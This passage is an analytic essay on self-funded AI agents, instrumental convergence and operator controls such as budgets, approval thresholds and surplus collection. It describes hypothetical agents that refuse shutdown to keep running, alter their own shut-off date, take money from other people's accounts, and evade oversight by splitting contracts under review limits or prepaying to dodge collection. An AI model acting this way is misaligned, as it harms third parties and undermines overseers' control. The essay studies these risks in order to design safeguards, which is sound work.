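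Animals mostly stop gathering a resource once they have enough of it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts the single-minded optimizer in arguments about instrumental convergence with evolved agents, which have no single quantity to maximize. A well-fed animal may sleep, or look for water or a mate. Some animals hoard food, but usually for a particular winter.

### An agent with 100 dollars

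Suppose an agent has 100 dollars and costs 3 dollars a day to run. It has to translate a book, which takes 30 days, and nobody will pay it for the translation. It needs 90 dollars, so it has 10 to spare. What it does next depends on what it is after:

| | Serves only the task | Regulates its own continuation | Wants to translate as many books as possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day, with $100 | Starts translating | Has 33 days' money, so it may do nothing about it yet | Starts translating, and looks for money if that would mean more books in the end |
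| After 10 days the cost rises to $4 a day, with $70 left | Needs $80, so it looks for another $10 | Has 17 days' money, so it looks for a lasting income or lower costs | Looks for money, as before |
| Day 30 at the original price, with $10 left | Stops | Has 3 days' money, so it urgently needs income if it hasn't found any | Starts another book and tries to pay for it |
| Someone then offers it steady work at $5 a day | Declines | Accepts, and may stop looking | Accepts if the money will bring more books than the work costs it, and goes on looking |

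For the first ten days, an observer might see no difference between the three agents. The price rise makes all three look for money, but the task-only agent needs 10 dollars once, while the self-regulating agent needs an income. If finding work usually takes 12 days, a self-regulating agent has to start looking by about day 21 even at the original price. It might also abandon the book for paid work, since finishing the book does nothing to keep it running.

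The task-only agent is less certain to stop than the table suggests. Bostrom describes an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them to be more certain of the number, and acquire more resources to do so. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and doesn't value the resources for anything else.

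The same could happen with the last 10 dollars. Suppose the finished translation has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, and each check costs a dollar and halves that chance. If the agent values a correct book at 100 dollars and counts its spending as a loss, the first check is worth 5 dollars, the second 2.50, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 63 cents. The fourth is worth less than it costs, so the agent stops after three and has 7 dollars left. If the agent places no value on unspent money, it will spend all 10 dollars on checks and then have a reason to earn more.

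A tester can better judge whether this checking agent is trying to survive by what it buys than by seeing it look for money on day 31. It will spend its last dollar on another check even if it then can't pay for hosting, which a self-regulating agent should pay for first.

### When a goal needs the agent indefinitely

An agent with an open-ended goal can need to keep running indefinitely because its task is never finished. Suppose an agent's only instruction is to keep a weather station's website online. For as long as the website matters, the agent has to pay its bills, renew its logins and prepare for price rises. It could pass every test of whether it notices and corrects a shortage, even though nobody told it to survive. Stopping would almost never serve the task best, so testing whether the agent stops when that would help its task would rarely distinguish it from a self-maintaining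 agent either.

A tester can separate the two explanations by offering the agent a successor that will look after the website just as well for a dollar a day less, if the agent hands over its wallet and shuts down. An agent that was running only for the website should agree once it has checked the successor's record, while one that was regulating its own continuation has a reason to refuse. Bostrom makes the related point that software agents that can easily copy themselves or switch machines may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

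Such an agent also has a reason to protect the goal itself, because it is more likely to keep the website online if it still wants to. The goal then leads the agent to preserve itself, and the agent preserves the goal, which looks rather like closure, the mutual dependence that helps to make a cell a self-maintaining system. A simple case from Gallow gives some support to the idea that an agent has reason to preserve its goal. In it, an agent chooses between keeping its desires, which leaves it free to pick either of two prizes later, and changing them, which commits it to one. If we draw the value of each result at random from the same range, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

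Even if agents do preserve their goals, the loop is usually not precarious, because an instruction stored in a file lasts without upkeep. It would be precarious if the goal survived only because the agent kept acting on it, as a working rule can when an agent repeatedly summarizes its own history. In principle, a need that began as a means to someone else's end could then become part of what the agent maintains, but an open-ended instruction is not enough to make that happen.

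### Harvey's argument about mortality

Harvey (2024) approaches AI risk from artificial life, a field that studies living systems by trying to build lifelike ones. Surveying the past century of AI, Harvey finds that nearly all of it has produced tools for people to use, with no agency or motivations of their own. Harvey argues that such tools lack motives because they cannot die and so have nothing at stake in what they do. Harvey concludes that if AI threatens humanity, the threat comes from the people who use it.

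*Life is Precious Because it is Precarious* (2017) argues that life matters to a living individual because the individual must constantly create the conditions of its own existence and can fail to do so.

The claim about motives fits today's self-funded agents quite well. They do little to produce what keeps them running, and when their money runs out they usually stop with their files intact, so they are barely mortal. But they can still be dangerous even when their users mean no harm. The agent whose goal is to translate as many books as possible might take money from other people's accounts to pay for more translation. It could do this without fearing death, and its user might be horrified. The user may still deserve blame for setting a careless goal, but an operator who worried only about malicious users would take the wrong precautions.

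Mortality would give an AI system a reason to keep going after its task is over, but a system can be dangerous without it. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that the more plausible and nearer threat is strong biological-style agency in digital systems, even without high intelligence. This worry is reasonable, since an invasive weed can ruin a lake without planning anything, and a self-maintaining program might likewise continue long after anyone had a use for it. But a mortal creature's needs can be limited. Once it is safe and fed, it may leave everything else alone, whereas an optimizer with an open-ended goal never reaches that point.

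Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, asks whether designers should deliberately make an otherwise ageless AI mortal by giving it an internal shut-off point. If motives come from mortality, the risk of doing this depends partly on whether the agent can change the shut-off date. An agent can do nothing to survive past a date it can't change, whereas an animal can relieve its hunger by eating. The danger is greater if the agent can move the date, by editing its own code or persuading its operator, because it can then act on any reason it has for continuing.

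### Limits on money and contracts, and what they cost

An operator can reduce an agent's reasons or opportunities for gathering resources without deciding whether it is a self-maintaining agent. The simplest limit is a fixed budget with an end date, such as 100 dollars and 30 days for the book. The host or the bank should enforce it, since an agent like the Automaton can edit most of its own code. If the budget is too tight, the work already done is wasted. For example, if the cost rises to 4 dollars a day after ten days, the agent runs out of money two and a half days before the book is finished. A budget of 110 dollars would cover the increase, but a larger budget also leaves the agent more to spend on other things if it finishes early.

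Operators can also keep an agent's earnings separate from its running costs. Customers pay the operator, who gives the agent a fixed allowance, so finding another customer doesn't let the agent run longer. But the agent can't use earnings from a good week to cover a bad one, and someone has to step in when prices rise. The separation fails if the operator gives larger allowances to agents that earn more, because an agent's income then still determines how long it runs.

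Another option is to require approval before the agent signs a new contract, rents another server or starts a copy of itself. A person would then check the decisions that matter most, because these change the terms of the agent's exchange with its environment. Ten requests a day at three minutes each would take half an hour, which costs 30 dollars a day if the person earns 60 dollars an hour, or ten times what the translating agent costs to run. The operator could review only contracts above 20 dollars, but an agent could split one 60-dollar contract into four of 15, so the total would need a limit too. An agent with one day's money left on a Friday evening may also run out of money and stop before anyone reads its request.

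Finally, the operator can take back any surplus, for example by collecting everything above 20 dollars each night. This keeps the agent from building up a large balance, but leaves it little protection against bad luck. The agent that gains a dollar on 60% of days will probably never run out if it starts with 20 dollars and can keep what it earns. If it can never hold more than 20, it will certainly run out eventually, though this may take a very long time. Nightly collection also gives an agent a reason to spend the money first, for example by paying for a year's hosting in the afternoon, so the operator has to count prepaid services as part of the surplus.

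A small budget slows down an agent whose goal is to translate as many books as possible. It could make a self-maintaining agent more active by keeping it close to its viability boundary, where an adaptive system has the most reason to act. A dependable allowance might stop the self-maintaining agent from looking for money, while the book-translating agent would use it to translate more books. An operator who doesn't know which kind of agent is running could prepay its hosting and model calls for a fixed period, in a form that the agent can't resell or spend on anything else. This would meet a self-maintaining agent's immediate need without giving an open-ended optimizer money to invest. The operator would lose some money if the agent ran out of useful work before the period ended, and an optimizer could still use the prepaid time to look for more money.
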